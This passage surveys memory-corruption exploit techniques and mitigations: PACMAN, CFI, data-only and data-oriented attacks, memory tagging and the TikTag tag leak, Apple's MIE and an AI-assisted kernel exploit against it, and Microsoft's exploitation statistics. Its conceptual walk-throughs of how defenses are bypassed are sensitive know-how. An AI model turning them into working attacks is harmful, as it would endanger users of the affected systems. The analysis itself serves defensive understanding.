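In 2022, researchers at MIT published PACMAN, an attack that tests guesses without causing a crash. Modern processors do not wait to find out which way a branch will go. They predict it, run the next instructions in advance, and throw the results away if the prediction was wrong. An error in work that the processor throws away never takes effect. PACMAN works as follows:

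1. The attacker uses a memory error to replace a signed pointer in the kernel with a forged one that carries a guessed code.
2. The attacker gets the processor to mispredict a branch, so that it checks the forged pointer and uses it only in work that it will throw away.
3. If the guess was right, the processor briefly accessed the address, and this leaves a trace in its cache of address translations. If the guess was wrong, there is no such trace.
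4. The attacker times some memory accesses to look for the trace, and repeats the process with the next guess.

Once a guessed pointer leaves a trace, the attacker uses it in normal execution. PACMAN demonstrated this against the kernel on the M1. The processor behavior it exploits is hard to remove from existing chips, but the attack requires a memory error that can overwrite a pointer. If an attacker has such an error and can run a program on the machine, PACMAN reduces pointer authentication to a delay.

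The byte-by-byte attack on stack canaries worked for a similar reason. In both cases, the secret was long enough to resist guessing if each wrong guess set the attacker back significantly, but attackers found a way to guess wrong with little consequence.

### Where adoption stands

*A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig et al., 2025) reports that Android and Windows have integrated CFI, but adoption on Linux is slow and support in Chromium and Firefox is limited. Chromium's developers focus on indirect and virtual calls.

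The main obstacle to using control-flow integrity is that real programs break its rules by accident. A programmer may store a function in a pointer whose type differs slightly from the function's own. Calling the function through that pointer works in practice, but the compiler's type checks treat the call as a violation. Burow and colleagues had to patch three benchmark programs to make them run with LLVM 3.9's checks. Developers have to find and fix each of these false alarms before release. *CFIghter* (2025) describes a tool meant to automate much of this work for older C and C++ code, which its developers tried on four projects.

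Houy and colleagues also tested whether Clang's CFI stops published attacks. The compiler offers seven variants, four for different kinds of calls and three for casts, which are places where a program treats an object as another type. The researchers looked for vulnerabilities since 2018 in open-source C and C++ programs with a public exploit or a demonstration of the bug, and chose one for each of four common types of memory error:

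| Program | Type of error | Result with CFI |
|---|---|---|
| sudo, which runs commands as administrator | Heap overflow | Blocked by the check on indirect calls |
| eSpeak NG, a speech synthesizer | Stack overflow | Blocked by the check on indirect calls |
| Bento4, a library for video files | Use after free | Not blocked |
| libxmljs, a library for XML files | Type confusion | Not blocked |

In both cases where CFI succeeded, the overflow had changed a function pointer, and the program stopped when it tried to use that pointer. In Bento4, the published demonstration only crashes the program and never touches a code pointer, so CFI had nothing to check. One CFI variant did stop Bento4, but because of an unrelated violation in the program's own code. In libxmljs, the mistake happens where code in different languages meets, and the program misreads an object without performing a cast that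 the compiler could see.

The researchers acknowledge that four examples cannot show how often CFI works. They reran existing attacks without trying to adapt them, and they accept that someone might find another way to exploit the two bugs whose attacks CFI blocked. None of the four projects turns CFI on by default.

The selection also left out the Linux kernel, which has its own version of CFI, and 28 vulnerabilities in browsers' just-in-time compilers. Clang cannot add checks to code generated while the program runs, so a browser has to protect that code in some other way. In Microsoft's Edge browser, the just-in-time compiler inserted the checks itself and registered each new function with Control Flow Guard. These checks have to cover every indirect jump, because an attacker can take over the whole process through a single unchecked one.

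## What can an attacker do without redirecting the program?

CFI and shadow stacks leave ordinary variables unprotected, so a data-only attack can succeed against both. In the example of the variable that records whether the current user is an administrator, a server's code might look like this:

```
1   administrator = no
2   read the user's message into a buffer          <- the overflow happens here
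3   if the password is correct:  administrator = yes
4   if administrator = yes:      let the user edit any account
```

A message that is too long overruns the buffer in line 2 and changes the variable to "yes". The password is wrong, so line 3 does nothing, and line 4 lets the attacker edit any account. Every jump in this run is legal, because the program needs both outcomes of line 4. ASLR does not help either, because the attacker overwrites a neighboring variable and needs no address.

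The research literature often calls these non-control-data attacks, because it uses "control data" for return addresses and function pointers.

### Five servers

An example of a data-only attack was in print before the Morris worm of 1988, but most researchers thought such attacks would rarely work on real software. In 2005, Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, tested this on open-source servers with well-documented flaws. For each one they built an attack that left all code pointers alone:

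| Server | What the attack changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WU-FTPD (file transfer) | The stored number of the logged-in user | The server kept administrator rights |
| Null HTTPD (web) | The folder of programs that visitors may run | Visitors could run any command |
| NetKit Telnetd (remote login) | The name of the program that asks for a password | The server opened a command shell instead |
| GHTTPD (web) | A pointer to the requested address, after the server had checked it | The server ran a forbidden program |
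| An SSH server (remote login) | The flag that records a successful login | The attacker logged in without a password |

An attacker may need to change only one stored number, as in the attack on the file server WU-FTPD. The server dropped its administrator rights after a user logged in, but took them back briefly whenever it opened a data connection. It then dropped them again by switching to the user's stored number. On Unix systems, user number 0 is the administrator, so once the attack had set the stored number to 0, the server kept administrator rights after the switch, and the user could replace the file that lists the system's accounts.

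Each attack gained the same privileges as a control-flow hijack through the same bug would have. For the SSH attack, however, Chen and colleagues disabled a checksum test that would have rejected their malicious packet. A public exploit for that bug already calculated the checksum, so the test was probably not a serious obstacle.

Chen and colleagues found data-only attacks harder to build. An attacker who hijacks control flow can run the same shellcode in almost any program, whereas a data-only attack requires knowing what the program's variables mean. The researchers failed to build one for the mail server Sendmail, which they knew less well. The bug also has to occur after the program stores the important value and before it last uses it, which rules out many targets. The SSH server set its login flag to false once, before a loop that read packets, and the bug was in the code that read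 them. One extra line setting the flag to false again after each packet would have stopped the attack.

Castro, Costa and Harris wrote in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (2006) that nobody had yet observed an attack in real use that didn't redirect the program. Chen and colleagues' explanation was that hijacking was easier, so attackers had no reason to try anything else until defenses blocked hijacking.

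### Computing with the program's own data

In *Automatic Generation of Data-Oriented Exploits* (2015), Hu, Chua and colleagues showed how to automatically find attacks that don't redirect the program, by joining two data flows that the program normally keeps apart. For example, a tool might connect the place where a server stores its private key to the code that sends replies. These attacks could change a chosen variable, such as a flag, or leak a chosen piece of memory, but could not carry out a longer computation.

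A year later, Hu, Shinde and colleagues, in *Data-Oriented Programming*, removed this limit. Their method works like ROP, but every gadget is on a path that the program may legally take. Here is a simplified version of their example, a server that handles messages in a loop. Assume that P, Q and the number of rounds left are stored just after the buffer:

```
repeat until no rounds are left:
    read a message into the buffer                 <- the overflow happens here
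    if it is a "copy" message:  copy the value at address P to address Q
    otherwise:                  add the value at address P to the value at Q
```

Suppose address 1000 holds 5, address 2000 holds 7, and the attacker wants their sum at address 3000. The first message overflows the buffer and sets P to 1000 and Q to 2000. The server does its usual addition, and address 2000 now holds 12. The second message is a copy message that sets P to 2000 and Q to 3000, and the server copies the 12 to address 3000. Each message also resets the number of rounds left, so the loop continues for as long as the attacker likes.

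The addition and the copy are data-oriented gadgets, and the loop that lets the attacker run them in any order is called a dispatcher. To branch on a result, the attacker also needs something that acts as an instruction pointer. In one real server, this was the pointer to the next command in the input, which the attacker could move to skip or repeat commands.

Hu and colleagues searched nine widely used programs and found 7,518 gadgets and 5,052 possible dispatchers. The number of programs at risk depends on how much of the attack has to work:

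| What they established | Programs, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| The program contains gadgets for every operation that arbitrary computation needs | 8 |
| A known bug in the program reaches a dispatcher and every type of gadget | 4 |
| They confirmed by hand that arbitrary computation is possible | 2 (ProFTPD and Wireshark) |
| They built complete attacks | 1 (ProFTPD, three attacks) |

Eight is the number of programs with the necessary parts, not the number of working attacks. The other six programs may still be unsafe, because checking gadgets by hand is slow and the researchers only sampled them.

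One of the attacks on ProFTPD stole the server's private encryption key. The key was at a random address, but a chain of eight pointers led to it, and the first pointer was at a fixed address because the main program was not randomized. In 24 rounds, the attack made the server follow the chain inside its own memory, without first leaking an address over the network as an ordinary exploit would have had to. Another attack used more than 700 exchanges with the server to turn it into a bot that carried out remote commands.

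The remaining attack matters most for CFI, which assumes that an attacker cannot write to read-only pages. The dynamic linker, which connects a program to its libraries, briefly turns off page protections so that it can adjust addresses. By corrupting the linker's data, the researchers could write to pages that were supposed to be read-only, including code, and then hijack control flow despite CFI.

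### Automating the search

Finding and ordering the gadgets was still mostly manual. *Block Oriented Programming* (Ispoglou, AlBassam and colleagues, 2018) introduced a compiler, BOPC, for this task. The user writes the desired behavior in a small language similar to C. BOPC looks for basic blocks in the target program that carry out each statement, then for legal paths between these blocks that don't disturb earlier results. It outputs a list of values to write to memory. If the attacker makes those writes, the program follows the chosen path by itself. The general search problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case, so BOPC tries short paths first and gives up after a time limit.

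Ispoglou and colleagues used BOPC to try 13 test tasks on 10 programs with known vulnerabilities, assuming an ideal CFI policy and a shadow stack. It succeeded in 105 of the 130 combinations, or 81%. Six of the tasks only set registers, modify a register or read memory, and these worked on all ten programs. The other seven worked in 45 of 70 combinations, or 64%. Starting a command shell, which is what many attackers want, worked on three programs. Five of the seven failures were in programs that never call the function for starting another program, so their legal paths contain no such call to reuse.

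The test conditions also favored the attacker. BOPC needs a bug that can write any value to any address, and a starting point that the program reaches after the writes. The researchers picked the starting points themselves and made the writes with a debugger. Carlini and colleagues had found no way to start a shell in nginx under ideal CFI, but their attacker had to start from a real bug in a worker process. This difference probably explains why BOPC could start one.

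Cheng, Ahmed and colleagues reproduced some of this work in a 2021 survey, *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks with Existing and Potential Defense Approaches*. They ran BOPC on nginx. It took about 30 minutes to analyze the program and five minutes to find a way to start a shell, though they too used a debugger to set up the attack. They also repeated the key theft from ProFTPD, an attack that called the vulnerable function more than 180 times. They suggest that a monitor could look for such unusual repetition, but it would not catch an attack that changes one flag once.

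### The kernel's own data

An operating system kernel stores a user number for each running program, and a program whose number becomes 0 gains administrator rights. An attacker who can write to kernel memory can set this number to 0 without redirecting the kernel.

W^X depends on page permissions, which are also data, because the kernel keeps them in tables in memory. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2017 attack on Linux that changed the table entries for the kernel's code pages to make those pages writable. The attacker could then put new code into the kernel, which undermined its CFI. The attack required the ability to read and write kernel memory, which the Linux kernel's documentation also assumes an attacker has in the worst case.

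Protecting this data is more practical than protecting every application, because one kernel runs on very many machines and its developers can identify the important data once. PTStore, a 2023 design, adds processor support for isolating page tables. *ROLoad-PMP* (2026) deals with securing sensitive operations in kernels and in firmware that runs without an operating system. Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, still considers the threat inadequately addressed, and a 2026 exploit on Apple hardware, covered in the next section, was also data-only.

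### Why no simple rule covers data

CFI applies the same rule to every program, and a compiler can recognize a function pointer from the way the program uses it. But a compiler can't distinguish the administrator variable, which controls access to accounts, from a yes-or-no value that records whether a user prefers large text, so someone who understands the program has to say which one matters.

Chen and colleagues sorted critical data into configuration, user input, user identity and data used to make decisions, but warned that the list was incomplete. Data-oriented programming makes any such list less useful. The attack in the loop example changed only two pointers and a counter, none of them secret or related to access rights. Protecting selected variables still stops attacks that target them directly, but stopping the rest would require protecting nearly all of a program's data.

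Data-flow integrity, the defense that Castro and his co-authors proposed in 2006, tries to do this. Before the program runs, a compiler works out which instructions may legitimately have written each value that the program reads. In the administrator example, only lines 1 and 3 write the variable, so line 4 should only ever read a value that came from one of them. While the program runs, a table records which instruction last wrote to each place in memory:

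1. Line 1 sets the variable, and the table entry for it becomes 1.
2. The overflow in line 2 changes the variable, and the entry becomes 2.
3. Before line 4 reads the variable, a check finds that 2 is not in the permitted set of 1 and 3, and stops the program.

The check needs no information about what the variable means. It also covers return addresses and function pointers. Extra checks on writes keep the attacker from changing the table.

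If the analysis cannot rule out that an instruction writes a value, it permits the write, so a correct program never triggers an alarm but some attacks get through. For example, the analysis Castro and colleagues used did not distinguish between the fields of one record. If the buffer and the administrator variable were in the same record, the analysis would permit line 2 to write to the variable, and the check would miss the overflow.

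Full data-flow integrity checks nearly every read and write, which slowed standard benchmarks by 103% on average. A version limited to code pointers and some local variables slowed them by 44%. The table takes two bytes for every four bytes of program memory, so memory use grew by about half. A web server slowed less because it spends much of its time waiting for the network. Its replies took 0.1% longer under light load, and its maximum throughput fell by 23%. Castro and colleagues considered this overhead low enough for web servers and browsers. Twelve years later, Ispoglou and colleagues knew of no practical defense based on data-flow integrity, and blamed the overhead.

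The cost of other software defenses also depends on how much they check. These figures come from different benchmarks and machines, so only the large differences mean much:

| Defense | What it checks | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Code-pointer integrity | Code pointers, and pointers that lead to them | 1.9% for C programs, 8.4% with C++ included |
| Write-integrity testing | That each write goes to an object the instruction may modify | 7% |
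| Data-flow integrity | That each value read came from a permitted instruction | 103% |
| SoftBound with CETS | Bounds and lifetimes, for full memory safety | 116% |

Code-pointer integrity does not protect the administrator variable. Write-integrity testing would stop many data-only attacks with an overhead near what vendors accept, reaching 25% in the worst case. It saves time by not checking reads, so an attacker can still leak a private key through an out-of-bounds read. Like CFI, it relies on an analysis that sometimes allows too much, and an attacker can use any write within an instruction's permitted set.

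## Does hardware memory tagging hold up better?

Data-flow integrity and write-integrity testing run their checks in software, and both depend on a compiler's estimate of which instruction may write where. With memory tagging, the processor checks every read and write and needs no such estimate. The check is the same whether the memory holds a return address or the administrator variable. It happens at step 2 of the 2013 model, when the program uses a bad pointer, so it can stop an attack before it corrupts anything.

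The best-known form of hardware memory tagging is Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE). Arm published the specification in 2019, and Google brought it to consumers with the Pixel 8 phone in October 2023.

### Matching tags

MTE divides memory into 16-byte blocks and gives each block a 4-bit tag (0 to 15). Pointers carry a tag too, in upper bits that the address doesn't need. When a program requests memory, the allocator picks a tag, assigns it to the blocks and returns a pointer with the same tag. Every copy of the pointer keeps the tag. At each access, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the block's and raises a fault if they differ.

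Suppose the buffer for the name is now on the heap, and the next object holds the administrator variable:

```
lower addresses
   bytes  0-15    buffer for the name            tag 4
   bytes 16-31    record with administrator flag tag 9
higher addresses
```

The pointer to the buffer has tag 4. The first 16 letters of a 20-letter name go in normally. The seventeenth would land in a block with tag 9, so the processor faults. Neither a stack canary nor CFI would have detected this overflow.

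Tags also help against the use after free with two record types. The program frees the record of type A, and the allocator changes the block's tag before reusing it for a record of type B. The dangling pointer still has the old tag, so the next access through it faults.

Programs need few or no changes, because the allocator and the operating system handle the tagging. But the whole allocation has one tag. If the buffer and the administrator flag are fields of one record, both have tag 4, and an overflow from the buffer into the flag passes every check.

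### Stopping at once, or a little later

In synchronous mode, the processor stops the faulty access. In asynchronous mode, it allows the access and sets a flag, which the operating system normally checks at the program's next system call. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* that this still catches the error before the program can affect anything outside itself, except through side channels and memory it shares with other programs. However, asynchronous mode does not identify the faulty instruction, so the bug is harder to find. A third mode checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously, which is an odd compromise for security because writes cause most of the corruption.

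The advantage of a late check is speed. A processor normally holds writes in a buffer and completes them later, but synchronous checking forces it to fetch the block's tag first. On one server, *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) recorded 2.6 times as many cache misses for writes with tagging on.

Noh and colleagues timed standard benchmarks with heap tagging on several processors. A value of 1.10 means that the program took 10% longer than without tagging:

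| Processor core | Asynchronous, average | Synchronous, average | Synchronous, worst test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8, fastest core | 1.08 | 1.56 | 6.64 |
| Pixel 8, middle core | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.83 |
| Pixel 8, low-power core | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| AmpereOne (servers) | Not offered | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| Apple M5 (laptops) | Not offered | 1.02 | 1.29 |

The M5 figures are preliminary and come from a newer set of benchmarks, on which AmpereOne averaged 1.03. According to Szekeres and colleagues, defenses with more than about 10% overhead are rarely widely adopted. In synchronous mode, all three Pixel cores exceed that threshold, while the M5 and AmpereOne stay within it on average, with some bad outliers. The worst result in the table occurs because the Pixel's fastest core handles checked writes one at a time. Ampere told the researchers that its next generation fixes the fault that caused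 AmpereOne's worst result, so the overhead may well fall.

### One guess in sixteen

If the allocator picks tags at random, a bad pointer has the right tag 1 time in 16. An attacker therefore has a 28% chance of at least one success after 5 independent tries, 51% after 11 and 64% after 16.

A 4-bit tag has only 16 possible values. The 2004 attack on Apache made about 150 guesses a second, and at that speed 16 tries take a tenth of a second. Random tags alone would therefore be a weak defense for a server that silently restarts crashed workers. They protect better if an exploit has to pass the check several times with separate guesses, since two guesses both succeed 1 time in 256 and three all succeed 1 time in 4,096.

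*Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) describes how an allocator can give neighboring buffers different tags, so that an overflow from one into the next always causes a tag mismatch. The 1 in 16 chance of a matching tag then applies to pointers that land further away and to many dangling pointers.

For everything else, the defense depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. Noh and colleagues imagine spyware such as NSO's Pegasus, which infects a phone without the victim touching anything, repeatedly crashing the app it attacks. The victim may notice, and the crash report alerts the app's developer and the phone's maker to the bug. Exploits of this kind cost millions of dollars, and companies that sell them need to use each one many times. An exploit that crashed the app 15 times out of 16 would be worth much less. This argument is about incentives and isn't a measurement,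 but it is a good one where crashes are rare and somebody reads the reports. It fails if the attacker can learn the tag beforehand.

### Reading the tag without a crash

StickyTags and *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) showed independently that attackers could discover memory tags on the Pixel 8, and *TikTag* presented complete attacks. As in PACMAN, the attacker tests guesses in speculative work that the processor will discard, so a wrong guess raises no fault. Here the guess is the tag on a pointer to the target address, and there are only 16 possible tags. If the guess is right, the processor loads a second, harmless location into its cache, but if it is wrong, the processor often stops before that load. The attacker tells the two cases apart by timing a read of the second location.

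Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, had earlier looked for traces of discarded tag checks in the cache and found none. Kim and colleagues found that a single check left no trace on the Pixel 8, but two or more close together did. A second version of the attack uses a shortcut in which the processor passes a newly written value directly to a later read.

The attacks on Chrome and the Linux kernel recovered a tag in under four seconds with a success rate above 95%. The first version worked in both synchronous and asynchronous mode, so the stricter synchronous checks did not stop it. An attacker who knows the tags can wait until they happen to match before triggering the bug, without having to forge a pointer.

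Arm acknowledged the problem in December 2023. The Android security team called it a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8 and paid a reward. Chrome's developers decided not to fix the leak because their JavaScript sandbox was never meant to keep memory contents or tags secret. Kim and colleagues partly agreed with this decision because Chrome did not enable tagging by default at the time.

Some uses of memory tagging work even if attackers know which tag each region has. A pointer with the wrong tag still cannot access the region, and overflows up to a certain length still fault. But an attacker who knows the tags and can change a pointer's tag bits knows which value to write, so most real allocators chose random tags.

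### Apple's version

Apple began studying memory tagging soon after it introduced signed pointers. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the original MTE had weaknesses that the company considered unacceptable in a defense. Apple worked with Arm on a revised specification, Enhanced MTE, released in 2022. In September 2025, it introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. MIE combines Enhanced MTE with two other parts and is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes.

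The first part is a set of typed allocators, which Apple had been adding to its systems since iOS 15. They place each object in memory according to its type. In the example with two record types, a record of type B could never occupy a block that had held type A, so the attacker could not get a number read as a function's address that way. Erlingsson's heap partitioning works on the same principle. These allocators protect whole pages, which are 16 kilobytes on iPhones, and that is too coarse to separate small objects of similar type.

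Apple fills this gap with tags, which it uses only for smaller allocations within one group of types to limit the number of checks. Neighboring blocks get different tags, and a block gets a new tag when it is reused. All checks are synchronous because Apple regards the delay in asynchronous checking as an opening for attackers. The original MTE did not check accesses to untagged memory such as global variables, so attackers could reach it freely with an out-of-bounds pointer from a tagged object. Enhanced MTE requires them to know the tag of the region the pointer came from.

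The third part protects the tags. The Secure Page Table Monitor, which runs with more privilege than the kernel, guards the memory that stores the tags, so even an attacker who controls the kernel should not be able to read or change them there. The system frequently reseeds the random number generator that produces the tags. Apple says it designed the processor so that tag values cannot influence work that the processor later discards, which addresses attacks like TikTag. Apple acknowledges that its first signed pointers leaked through timing differences of this kind.

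Spectre variant 1 can still leak data, but to a lesser extent. An attacker gets the processor to run ordinary code past a bounds check, in work it later discards, and then reads the result through a side channel. Known general fixes slow programs too much. Apple limited how far such a read can reach, and estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable places in the code for a 95% chance of a working exploit, unless one of them happens to be related to the bug. It did not publish the data behind this estimate.

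### An attack team from the start

Apple tested MIE with attackers who knew the defense, unlike the first tests of canaries and CFI. Its offensive research team attacked MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype hardware, and Apple changed the design in response.

For the final evaluation, the team took exploit chains (series of exploits that together take over a device) that attackers had used against Apple's systems and tried to rebuild them for a device with MIE, replacing bugs that no longer worked with other bugs. Since these chains predated MIE, the team also chose the newer vulnerabilities it thought most likely to survive and went through every way of exploiting them. Apple reports that the team could not rebuild any of the chains, even with substantial effort. A chart of six real chains shows which steps the typed allocators, the tags or both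 block, and most chains fail at several steps.

Apple's test is much better than the early ones, but outsiders cannot check it. Apple picked the bugs, judged which were most promising and published none of the attempted attacks. It also tested against the bugs its team knew of in 2025.

Apple conceded that some bugs survive MIE. Its example is an overflow inside a single allocation, like the one from the buffer into the flag of the same record. It called such bugs extremely rare and said that fewer still would lead to a full exploit. It claimed that MIE would make spyware that relies on memory corruption far more expensive to develop and maintain.

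### Calif's exploit

About eight months later, Calif, a small California security firm, announced the first public macOS kernel exploit that works on a machine with MIE. It targeted macOS 26.4.1 on an Apple M5 Mac. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April 2026, and he, Dion Blazakis and Josh Maine had a working exploit by 1 May. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview helped them find the bugs and write the exploit. The researchers reported their work to Apple in person.

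The exploit starts from an unprivileged user account, makes only normal system calls, and ends with a command shell that has administrator rights. It corrupts data rather than code pointers, so signing code pointers did not stop it.

Calif held back the details until Apple released fixes in macOS 26.6. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) then described the two bugs in July. Both are in the kernel code that connects a Mac to folders on a network server, and exploiting either one requires a server that the attacker controls.

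The first is a type confusion. The kernel sends the server a request and keeps a small record on its stack for handling the reply. The reply includes a label for its type. The kernel's code used this label to determine the record's type without checking that it matched the request, so a malicious server could make the kernel read the record as the wrong type. The record's first field is a number that the attacker can influence, but the kernel then reads it as a pointer.

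The second bug leaks old data from kernel memory. The kernel reserves a large buffer, requests part of a file from the server, and copies the full requested length to the program without checking how much data arrived. If the server reports success but sends nothing, the program receives whatever was already in the buffer.

### Why the tags matched

Blazakis and colleagues do not spell out why these bugs got past tagging, but the general reason is that a tag check only tests whether a pointer currently belongs to the allocation it accesses. In both bugs, the first wrong access passes that test.

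In the type confusion, the kernel reads a live record through a valid pointer and stays within its bounds. It misinterprets the bytes, which a tag can't detect because tags don't record the data's type. The typed allocators separate types on the heap, but this record is on the stack, so they don't control its placement. In the leak, the kernel reads its own buffer within bounds. A tag identifies a block's current owner, but doesn't show whether that owner has written to the block since the previous owner released it. The buffer can be up to about 16 megabytes and probably has no tag of its own, because Apple tags only smaller allocations, but a tag would not have prevented the leak.

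A check could still have caught the next step. When the kernel uses the attacker's number as a pointer, the number must contain a usable address and, for tagged memory, the right tag. Leftover kernel memory is a natural source of both, since a stored pointer includes its tag. The two bugs would then be another case, as with ASLR, of a leak supplying the secret that a memory error needs. This is an inference, because the July post says only that the two bugs can be combined to read and write kernel memory. The full method was due to be presented at the Black Hat conference on 5 August, with a technical report to follow. Calif's list of its Apple research, which runs to 30 September, does not include that report.

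Memory safety in the strict sense would not have stopped the leak either, because the kernel reads a valid buffer within its bounds. Languages such as Rust prevent such leaks with a separate rule that ordinary code cannot read memory until it has been written. Clearing the buffer first would also have prevented the leak.

### A Mac is not an iPhone

Apple's claim concerns mercenary spyware, which it says is behind the only system-level attacks on iPhones that it sees in real use. Such an attack starts outside the phone, for example with a message, and has to take over an app, escape its sandbox and then attack the kernel. MIE can interfere at each stage. Calif's attacker already has an account on the Mac and runs a program there, so the exploit covers only the last stage. On an iPhone, the attacker would also face a rule that only signed code may run, which the Secure Page Table Monitor helps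 enforce. Apple's *Operating system integrity*, part of its security guide, explains that macOS has no such restriction because Macs are meant to run any code.

Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI, gives root access* described the practical impact as limited, since Macs are rarely used as multi-user servers, but warned that tricking somebody into running a program is fairly easy. The exploit therefore doesn't refute Apple's claims about iPhone spyware. Calif agrees that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof", and repeats Apple's finding that it disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including two recently leaked exploit kits.

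Calif's bypass of the kernel protection is harder to dismiss as a Mac-only problem because the security guide lists the M5 among the processors with MIE and describes its kernel protection in the same terms as the iPhone's. Apple's team had looked for bugs that would survive MIE and reported that the few remaining effects were too unreliable to use. Three unusually skilled people, helped by a model, then found a usable pair of bugs, and by their own account needed about five days to turn them into a polished exploit. Soha's *Apple nghiên cứu hệ thống phòng thủ 'đỉnh cao' mất 5 năm*, a Vietnamese news report, relays from the Wall Street Journal that Michał Zalewski, a former Google security researcher who reviewed the work but took no part in it, found the technique notable because of the effort Apple has put into securing macOS.

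One success in five days does not establish the average time needed to build an exploit under MIE. Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July, and Blazakis and colleagues describe the two used in this exploit as especially, though not uniquely, powerful. They do not say how many of the others they tried to exploit, or how many of those attempts MIE stopped.

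## Have mitigations made real attacks rarer or more expensive?

Attackers have bypassed every mitigation described so far, but a mitigation that some attackers can bypass may still stop others or raise their costs. Checking this requires counts of real attacks, which are hard to get because attackers hide their work. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) described public research on zero-day vulnerabilities and their exploits as sparse. Most of the counts come from companies whose own products are under attack, chiefly Microsoft and Google.

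### Microsoft's series

Microsoft tracks how many of its vulnerabilities have a known exploit within 30 days of the patch. Slides that Microsoft presented at the Black Hat conference in 2016 give yearly figures for flaws that let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges:

| Year of patch | Vulnerabilities patched | Exploited within 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 121 | 24 | 20% |
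| 2007 | 111 | 18 | 16% |
| 2008 | 133 | 19 | 14% |
| 2009 | 155 | 25 | 16% |
| 2010 | 218 | 61 | 28% |
| 2011 | 199 | 43 | 22% |
| 2012 | 141 | 25 | 18% |
| 2013 | 287 | 21 | 7% |
| 2014 | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| 2015 | 414 | 18 | 4% |

Matt Miller, an engineer at the Microsoft Security Response Center, updated the series in a 2019 talk. By then the share was 2–3%, according to BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019).

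Much of this fall comes from the growing number of patches. Attackers exploited 18 flaws in both 2007 and 2015, but the share dropped from 16% to 4% because Microsoft patched almost four times as many flaws in 2015. If a researcher uses an automated tool to find a flaw that no attacker would ever have used, the share falls but nobody is safer. But attackers in 2015 had far more published flaws to choose from and did not exploit more of them, as one would expect if most flaws had become too hard to use.

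The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. In a separate count, Microsoft reported that the number of exploited remote-code flaws fell by 70% between 2010 and 2013, and thought mitigations such as ASLR and DEP were the likely reason. But 2010 was the worst year in the table, and the 21 exploited flaws of 2013 are slightly more than the totals for 2007 and 2008. Exploitation also peaked after Windows had gained both defenses, DEP in 2004 and ASLR with Vista. Microsoft's explanation could still be right, because many programs did not turn the defenses on for years and many people kept using old versions of Windows.

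The share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors stayed at about 70% from 2006 to 2019, according to Miller's later slides, Microsoft (2020), which list similar figures for macOS (72%), iOS (66%) and serious flaws in Chrome (60%). The mix of errors changed, however. Stack corruption fell from 31 cases in 2006 to 11 in 2019, while out-of-bounds reads of the heap rose from 1 to 94. Such reads can leak the addresses that ASLR randomizes, so ASLR may have made people look harder for them.

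Use-after-free cases peaked at 184 in 2014 and fell to 93 in 2016. Duo's *Being on the Latest Windows Version Can Thwart Zero Days* (2019) links the drop to MemGC, a defense that Microsoft added to its browsers in 2015. When a program frees an object, MemGC fills it with zeros but does not release the memory until it finds no remaining pointers to the object. A dangling pointer then points to zeros instead of an attacker's data.

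Microsoft (2019) took the constant share of memory errors as proof that tools and guidance for developers were not preventing them. The constant share is not evidence against mitigations, which are not meant to remove bugs.

### Many defenses at once

The strongest evidence in the 2016 slides is about Internet Explorer. Microsoft patched 116 remote code execution flaws in the browser in 2013, 226 in 2014 and 188 in 2015, but the number that attackers used as zero-days fell from eight to four to one. Attackers were known to be using an exploit for an unpatched flaw on 135 days in 2013, 45 in 2014 and six in 2015.

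Between June 2014 and October 2015, Internet Explorer received two rounds of hardening against use-after-free exploits, a block on outdated versions of Java, Control Flow Guard, a defense called Type Protector, and MemGC. The yearly totals can't show which of these changes mattered. The totals also leave out exploits for the Flash browser plug-in, which the slides chart separately.

According to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*, Miller reported that worms such as Nimda and Sasser were no longer a regular occurrence on Windows. He credited DEP and ASLR, along with sandboxes, a protected viewing mode in Office, and the firewall that Windows XP turned on by default. A firewall can block a worm's connection even if the program behind it has a memory error, so the decline in worms does not show how much DEP and ASLR contributed.

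Comparing versions of Windows avoids some of these problems because it looks at the same attacks in the same years. Duo reports Miller's finding that only about 40% of the Windows zero-days used from 2015 to 2019 worked against the latest version. Duo adds that mitigations stopped two out of three attacks where the latest version still had the flaw. Both figures cannot be right for the same attacks, because if only a third succeeded where the flaw was present, no more than a third could have succeeded overall. The figures would be consistent if mitigations instead caused two thirds of the failures. Out of 100 zero-days, 40 would then have worked on the latest Windows, 40 would have failed because of a mitigation, and 20 would have failed because the flaw was absent.

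Stone (2020), of Google's Project Zero, found a similar proportion for 2019, when only 4 of the 11 detected Microsoft zero-days targeted the latest release of Windows. But an attacker whose victim runs an old version has no reason to make the exploit work on a new one, so the exploit's failure on the new version does not prove that the attacker could not have adapted it.

Stone also warned against reading much into which products are attacked most. Microsoft products accounted for more than half of the zero-days detected in 2019, partly because other companies can run detection tools on Windows. More people looking with different methods will find more attacks. The same bias could hide an improvement or a decline in any of these series.

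Miller's data do support the narrower conclusion that mass attacks through new software flaws became unusual. In 2018, 90% of the zero-days against Microsoft products were used in targeted attacks, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft*, a copy of a news report on the talk. Many other attackers turned to tricking people through phishing or technical-support scams, which need no memory error, so some of the benefit to ordinary users was a change in how criminals attacked them.

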